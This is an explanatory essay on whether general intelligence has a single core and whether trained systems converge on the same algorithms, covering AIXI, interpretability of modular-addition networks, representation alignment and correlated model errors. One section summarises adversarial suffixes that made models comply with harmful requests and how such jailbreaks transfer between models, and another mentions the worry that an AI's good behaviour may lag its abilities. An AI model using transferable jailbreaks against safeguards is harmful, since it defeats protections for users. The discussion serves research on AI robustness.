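K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates an environment, and V is the agent's expected reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hutter had already defined *AIXI*, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It predicts much as Solomonoff induction does and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

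The ranking of agents depends on the reference machine because K does. Suppose two environments take 2 and 5 bits to describe. An agent that gets full reward in the first and none in the second scores 1/4, while an agent with the opposite results scores 1/32. If another reference machine swaps the two description lengths, the first agent scores 1/32 and the second scores 1/4.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the choice of universal Turing machine can make AIXI perform badly. For any computable policy, however poor, they describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no more reward once the agent deviates. They then construct a machine on which this environment has a very short program, so AIXI initially assigns it a probability close to 1.

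In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts a 0 or 1, and the policy is right only a third of the time. AIXI expects about 0.33 per step if it follows the policy. Suppose Leike and Hutter's machine gives the threatening environment ten times as much weight as all the alternatives together. AIXI then expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, if it deviates, so it keeps following the policy and does worse than random guessing. Its observations never count against the threat, because they are the same whether or not the threat is real.

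The invariance theorem doesn't help because an agent's beliefs affect what it gets to observe. In pure prediction, the next symbol arrives whatever the learner predicted, so a bad starting belief eventually loses weight. But AIXI may never try the action that would expose its mistake. The bad machine needn't be very different from a normal one. In this case, a translator of about 4 bits is enough for it to run the normal machine's programs.

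On a machine chosen in this way, AIXI can score close to the minimum on the original measure of intelligence. The measure can also be misleading, since Leike and Hutter show that on another machine, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

An agent that explores more can escape some of these traps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But according to Leike and Hutter, one agent designed to explore enough has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging.

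Another remedy would be to find a natural reference machine, but nobody has found a convincing one. A 2010 attempt weighted each machine by how easily other machines could imitate it, but no stable set of weights exists. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using a machine with access to all the information the learner already has, so that anything the learner can easily look up has a short description. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than one based on this machine only if its code contains extra information about the data. Their result covers only prediction, so it doesn't solve AIXI's problem with exploration. Their choice of machine also makes the ideal learner depend on what it starts out knowing. Even in theory, then, universal induction defines a different learner for each reference machine, and for agents the differences can be decisive.

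### Does intelligence have a simple core?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that general intelligence has a simple core, roughly the most effective way to revise beliefs and choose actions. People who expect a "sharp left turn" often rely on this idea. If the same core makes a system good at physics, programming and business, a system that acquires it could improve at all three at once. Yudkowsky doesn't think there is an equally simple core for wanting what people want, so the system's good behaviour might not keep up with its abilities.

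Supporters of a simple core often compare it to universal computation. A machine needs only a few basic operations to run any program, given enough time and memory, and a machine that falls just short of this has strict limits. They also compare the core to probability theory, in which a few reasonable requirements lead to a single set of rules for handling uncertainty. The world also contains regularities at many levels, from particles to markets, and an agent that can model any of them could work in any field.

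One objection to the idea of a single general algorithm is that ordinary computers became universal decades ago without becoming generally intelligent. Supporters answer that a system also needs a way to plan with the models it builds. AIXI has one, and AIXI can be defined in a few lines, so in one sense a simple core exists. But AIXI needs unlimited computing power. A real system has to ignore some possibilities, and the shortcuts it uses to select them may account for most of its practical ability and most of its weaknesses. Even if general systems share a simple core, they may use different shortcuts and fail under different conditions.

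### Or is generality a collection of skills?

The essay *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* takes the opposite possibility seriously. It proposes a subtraction test, which starts by supposing that separate narrow systems could do everything people want from a general system, such as mathematical reasoning and long projects. If nothing valuable would then be missing, "generality" may be just a name for a long list of skills.

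The essay's best argument is that a system can have more skills than another but be worse at transferring them. One system might have 1,000 skills, none of which helps with the others, while another has 100 skills that each extend a little beyond what it has practised. The first could score higher on a broad benchmark, but only the second might be able to work through a series of unfamiliar problems by building on what it has just worked out. The essay also notes that different abilities seem to improve at different rates as models grow, which would be surprising if they all depended on one core.

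Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be general only relative to a stated set of tasks, with stated probabilities and resource limits. He proves that an arbitrarily small shift in the tasks can make a system no longer count as general. If the shift replaces only a few tasks, though, the system's success rate changes little. Suppose a system must succeed on at least 95% of tasks to count as general, and one succeeds on exactly 95%. Replacing 0.1% of the tasks with ones it fails on could disqualify it, but its success rate would fall to 94.9% at worst. The rate could fall much further if every task changed slightly and the system could no longer do many of them.

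Separate skills can't explain everything, though. With enough varied training tasks, the transformers that Raventós and colleagues studied learned to handle new ones. A system with separate skills also needs a way to choose among them when a task fits none well, and that choice may require a general ability. Both views could be partly right about the same system, which might use a general method for some problems and memorised shortcuts for others. Its robustness would then depend on which of these a perturbation disrupts.

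### What the number of algorithms would imply

If there are only a few general algorithms, testing one system could reveal a lot about others that use the same algorithm. Researchers or attackers who found a weakness in one system would know where else to look for it, and a defence that worked on one system would be more likely to work on the rest.

Suppose ten companies each run a system that has a 5% chance of having a serious hidden weakness. If the systems are all alike, there is a 5% chance that all ten have it and a 95% chance that none do. If their weaknesses are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one system has a weakness, but almost no chance that all ten do. The average number of affected systems is 0.5 in both cases, but the identical systems are far more likely to fail together.

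Testing one system is also more informative when the systems are alike. If a thorough test shows that the first system doesn't have the weakness, the other nine don't either. If the weaknesses are independent, each of the others still has a 5% chance of having it and needs its own test. Testers would also have to decide which conditions matter for each system, because Majumdar proves that no computer program can correctly certify generality in every case.

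Real systems probably fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on more than the number of algorithms. Systems with different algorithms may share a weakness because they learned from the same flawed data, just as insertion sort and mergesort will both put a misspelt name in the wrong place. Systems may also differ despite sharing a basic algorithm, as Li and Teng's approximate predictors do. To find out how far a result carries over to other systems, testers could apply the same perturbations to several independently trained systems and check whether they fail on the same cases.

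## Do learners that become general arrive at the same algorithm?

Even if many general algorithms are possible, training might lead most systems to the same one. Researchers can test this on modular addition, the clock-like arithmetic that Nanda and colleagues used to study grokking. The networks are small enough that researchers can read the learned algorithm from the weights and compare it across networks.

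### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and concluded that the networks learn at least two procedures. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, much as a 12-hour clock face places the hours 30° apart.

The "clock" procedure, which Nanda and colleagues found, adds the angles. For 10 + 3, adding 300° and 90° gives a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

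The "pizza" procedure finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints of 10 and 3, of 0 and 1, of 4 and 9, and of every other pair that adds up to 1 are all on the same line through the centre, at 15°. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The weakness also shows in the scores, because the pizza multiplies the clock's score for each possible answer by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are:

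pizza score = |cos(πk(a − b) / p)| × clock score

Here p is how many numbers there are, and k is the number of windings, as before. The clock always gives the right answer a score of 1, but the pizza gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite on the circle.

Networks get around this by using several circles with different values of k, so numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another. Zhong and colleagues removed all but three circles from one network of each kind. The clock network still got every sum right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. Networks that are equally accurate when intact can therefore differ in how well they tolerate damage, although this comparison included only one of each kind.

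A network's design affected which procedure it learned. The clock requires multiplying numbers, which a transformer can do with its attention layers. Networks with weakened attention tended to learn the pizza, as did wider networks, and some networks seemed to combine the two procedures. But by the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not fully explain.

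### One procedure in several versions?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after the theorem that splits a modular sum into smaller ones.

One example is 50 + 51 modulo 91, where 91 is 7 × 13. The two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 7, which add up to 3. They leave remainders of 11 and 12 when divided by 13, which add up to 23, or 10 after subtracting 13. Only one number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. That number is 10, which equals 101 − 91.

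A prime number such as 59 can't be split this way, but the networks do something similar. Each neuron responds when the answer lies in a particular stretch of one of the circles. Each stretch contains many numbers, but stretches from several circles together identify a single answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and they saw this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler designs.

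The simplest one-layer networks, which don't learn their own representation of the numbers, fit less neatly because they use about p/2 circles. Adding a second layer or a learned representation reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they acknowledge that the simplest networks may be learning something significantly different that researchers have missed.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of networks, as well as the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, even the published clock network arranged pairs of numbers in the disc shape expected of a pizza network. They conclude that the clock algorithm, as first described, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. In networks that receive the two numbers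 side by side, they found that the pairs lie instead on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They treat this as part of the same family because a torus can be flattened into the disc, but other researchers might reasonably count it as a second algorithm.

If the clock and pizza networks do run the same algorithm, they show that two networks can run the same algorithm yet tolerate different amounts of damage.

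Part of this result also holds in much broader systems. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix, like a circle stretched into a spiral, and add them with a clock-like method. *Close enough?* (2026) cites evidence that wave-like representations of numbers recur across families of language models.

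### Two readings of the same networks

A *permutation* is a way of rearranging objects. Five cards have 120 permutations, and doing one and then another has the same effect as some third permutation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to predict the third permutation from the first two.

Mathematicians can represent each permutation by a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them and choose the answer whose matrix best matches the product. The clock procedure is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

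In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design and task but concluded that the networks sort permutations into sets called *cosets*, such as all the permutations that move card 1 to position 5. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of card and position hold is enough to identify any permutation. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a simple circuit for whether a permutation is odd or even.

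They also tested their account by changing how the neurons respond. A neuron in these networks normally outputs zero when its total input is negative. In the coset account, what matters is whether this total is zero, so a neuron that treated −2 like +2 should work better. When they made this change, the networks' loss fell, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams were partly right. The networks do use matrices, but the matrices shuffle a small set of learned points, which also produces the coset pattern. To check this explanation, the researchers used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, whereas proofs based on the coset account alone guaranteed nothing.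 The researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks, so after three studies of a network with a single hidden layer, there was still no complete account of what all the trained copies were doing.

### Counting at different levels

How many algorithms these networks learn depends on how closely two networks have to match. For modular addition, the possibilities include:

| What has to match | Number of algorithms |
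|---|---|
| Every weight | About one per training run |
| Which five circles are used, with 113 numbers | Up to 3.8 million |
| How positions on the circles are combined | Two or more, or one, depending on the study |
| The strategy of narrowing down the answer on several circles | Perhaps one |

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same circuits, from weak universality, in which networks follow the same principles but differ in the details. They found evidence only for the weak form. Networks with the same design and training data used different matrices, and different numbers of them, depending on their random starting weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

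Pizza networks that follow the same procedure can still differ in robustness. Each is weakest on sums whose numbers are nearly opposite each other on its circles, so networks with different circles will have different weak points.

Algorithms are harder to count inside language models. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), methods for finding circuits pick out different parts of a model for copying common words than for copying rare ones, although the computation is the same. Such methods could make one algorithm look like several. Researchers could also mistake several algorithms for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, and found that a circuit from one variant explained the model's behaviour on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

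### Do capable models represent the world alike?

Researchers can't yet work out the whole algorithm a large model uses, but they can compare its internal representations with those of other models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as models grow and train on more diverse tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence was that language models and vision models represent things in partly similar ways, even though they learn from different kinds of data.

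To measure this, researchers take about a thousand images with captions. For each image, they find the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represents as most similar to its caption. If three of those captions belong to those images, the pair scores 0.3. Unrelated models would average about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models had higher scores on one measure, but they saw only a very weak trend with another common measure, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.

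*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that size alone can raise such scores. Some measures give higher scores to networks with wider layers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image and measuring how high the scores still rose. After the correction, the trend largely disappeared from measures that compare the overall shape of the representations. Image and text models still agreed on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

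The trend also weakens with more images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) used a million items instead of about a thousand and found that capability made much less difference. With so many images, the ten nearest to a given image may differ only in small details, so models may agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that scores stay stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of items.

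Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found the trend again in 21 newer and older language models, provided the captions were informative. A language model's similarity to a vision model correlated with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 0.66 with detailed captions written by people and 0.46 with captions from Wikipedia. Similarity had no significant correlation with scores on mathematics problems, so it seems to reflect knowledge about the world more than general ability. Vision and language models shared at most a little over 30% of neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. Part of this gap may come from the captions, since *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) explains that the quirks of a single caption lower the measured similarity.

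Similarity may also depend more on how a model learns than on how general it is. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, models trained separately on different kinds of data must learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. It also reports that a text model with 109 million weights, trained with a suitable objective, matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did.

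Even identical representations wouldn't prove that two models run the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms, the clock and the pizza, that start from the same circle, so every number has the same neighbours, but compute with it differently. The same algorithm can also use different representations. On a 12-hour clock face, the nearest neighbours of 5 are 4 and 6. If the numbers wind around the circle five times instead of once, the nearest neighbours of 5 are 0 and 10, and the clock algorithm works just as well.

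### The same wrong answers

Shared mistakes may be better evidence of a shared algorithm than shared correct answers, because a question usually has only one right answer and several wrong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Two models that each chose at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. When both were wrong, real models agreed much more often, and more accurate models agreed more than less accurate ones. Models also agreed more if they had the same developer, the same basic design or a similar size.

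In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This makes a majority vote among models less useful. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Surprising outcomes account for part of any such correlation, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure comes from earlier research, which may have used different questions.

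Shared mistakes are a problem for anyone who relies on several models to catch each other's errors, but they are weak evidence that the models use the same algorithm. Some questions have one tempting wrong answer that would also fool people. The most accurate models fail mainly on the hardest questions, or on questions where the official answer is wrong. If the official answer is wrong, models that agree on the correct answer would seem to share an error.

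### Attacks that work on several systems

If two systems ran the same algorithm, an attack on one should often work on the other. In experiments, the success rate varies widely between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for seemingly meaningless strings of text that made openly available models comply with harmful requests. When they tried several of these strings on each request, they succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 66% of the time against PaLM 2, but only about 2% of the time against Claude 2. The strings may have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because they were developed partly on Vicuna, a model trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

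In contrast, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 models that accept both images and text, and reported in 2024 that attacks hidden in images rarely transferred from one model to another.

Go programs share a weakness more clearly. The adversary that trapped KataGo with rings of stones also won a small share of its games against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training against them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero with it. These two programs were trained separately, but both learned by self-play with similar networks and search methods, so this doesn't show that every strong Go program would have the same weakness.

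Training data can explain why attacks transfer even between networks that work differently. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a classifier mislabelled them, for example by calling a dog a cat. They then trained a new network only on the altered photographs, using the classifier's wrong answers as the labels. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns that fooled the first classifier must therefore have been useful for classifying the original data. Other networks trained on that data are likely to learn the same patterns, and the same attack can then fool them.

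Language models share even more. Developers collect much of the same text from the web, and some train their models on the output of other companies' models. A false claim that is common online could end up in all of them. To separate the effects of data and algorithm, researchers would have to train different designs on the same data and the same design on different data, then compare the errors. Comparing models from a single developer isn't enough, because they usually share both data and algorithm.

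### Crows, octopuses and rewired ferrets

Animals offer more independent examples. Mammals last shared an ancestor with birds about 320 million years ago and with octopuses more than 500 million years ago. The older ancestor was probably a small, worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. Yet some crows make tools, and octopuses can learn to open jars.

The *neocortex*, the outer part of a mammal's brain, has six layers of cells, while the corresponding region in birds consists mainly of clusters of cells. In 2025 a team led by Fernando García-Moreno compared how this region develops in chicks, geckos and mice. Sensory circuits that do similar jobs in birds and mammals formed at different times and in different places, which suggests that they evolved separately. Another study that year found that birds and mammals have kept many of the same types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the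 activity of other cells. The circuits may therefore have evolved separately but use some inherited cell types.

In the part of the octopus brain that is important for memory, signals spread from about 2 million cells to about 25 million smaller ones and then converge on far fewer. The memory centres of insects spread signals out in a similar way. But a wiring map published in 2023 showed that most of the small octopus cells receive input from only one cell in the previous stage, while the insect cells typically combine input from several. Whether octopuses and insects arrived at the same solution again depends on the level of detail at which we compare them.

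In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex carries out the same basic operation. To test how flexible the cortex is, Mriganka Sur and colleagues later operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eyes grew into a part of the brain that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2000 the team reported on ferrets that had one side of the brain rewired and were trained to tell lights from sounds. These ferrets treated a light as a light even when only the rewired side could detect it.

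Some AI researchers took this as a sign that the brain has one learning algorithm, which can handle whatever input it receives. The experiments show that a region can learn to process a sense it doesn't normally handle. But the rewired cortex was less orderly than normal visual cortex, and the ferrets' vision through it was less sharp, so the regions aren't fully interchangeable. Gary Marcus and colleagues argued in 2014 that the cortex probably uses many different elementary computations.

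The ferret results are also evidence about a learning procedure rather than what it learns, since the same auditory cortex would have learned to process sound if Sur's team had left it alone. All mammals inherited their neocortex from a common ancestor, so its uniformity can't show that separate learners would arrive at the same design.

### From arithmetic to general intelligence

Flexible problem-solving evolved separately in crows, apes and octopuses, so it probably doesn't depend on a single lucky accident. But these animals may use the same algorithm or different ones, and nobody can yet read the algorithm from a crow's brain as researchers can from a small network's weights.

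Small tasks give clearer answers, but there is reason to doubt that those answers apply to general intelligence. Modular addition has an exact mathematical structure that limits how a small network can solve it efficiently, but medical diagnosis and business planning have no such structure. Researchers can also check all 3,481 sums modulo 59, whereas two general systems that have agreed on every test so far might still differ on the next one.

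General systems also have to do many things. Suppose general intelligence required 100 separate skills, and each could be learned in just two ways. If the choices were independent, there would be about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and two systems would almost certainly learn at least one skill differently.

Huh and colleagues argue the opposite, that systems should become more alike as they learn to do more, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A representation used only to tell cats from dogs could ignore almost everything else in a picture, but one also used for driving, drawing and answering questions would have to keep much more. This is a good reason to expect general systems to capture much of the same information, but it doesn't imply that they will process it in the same way.
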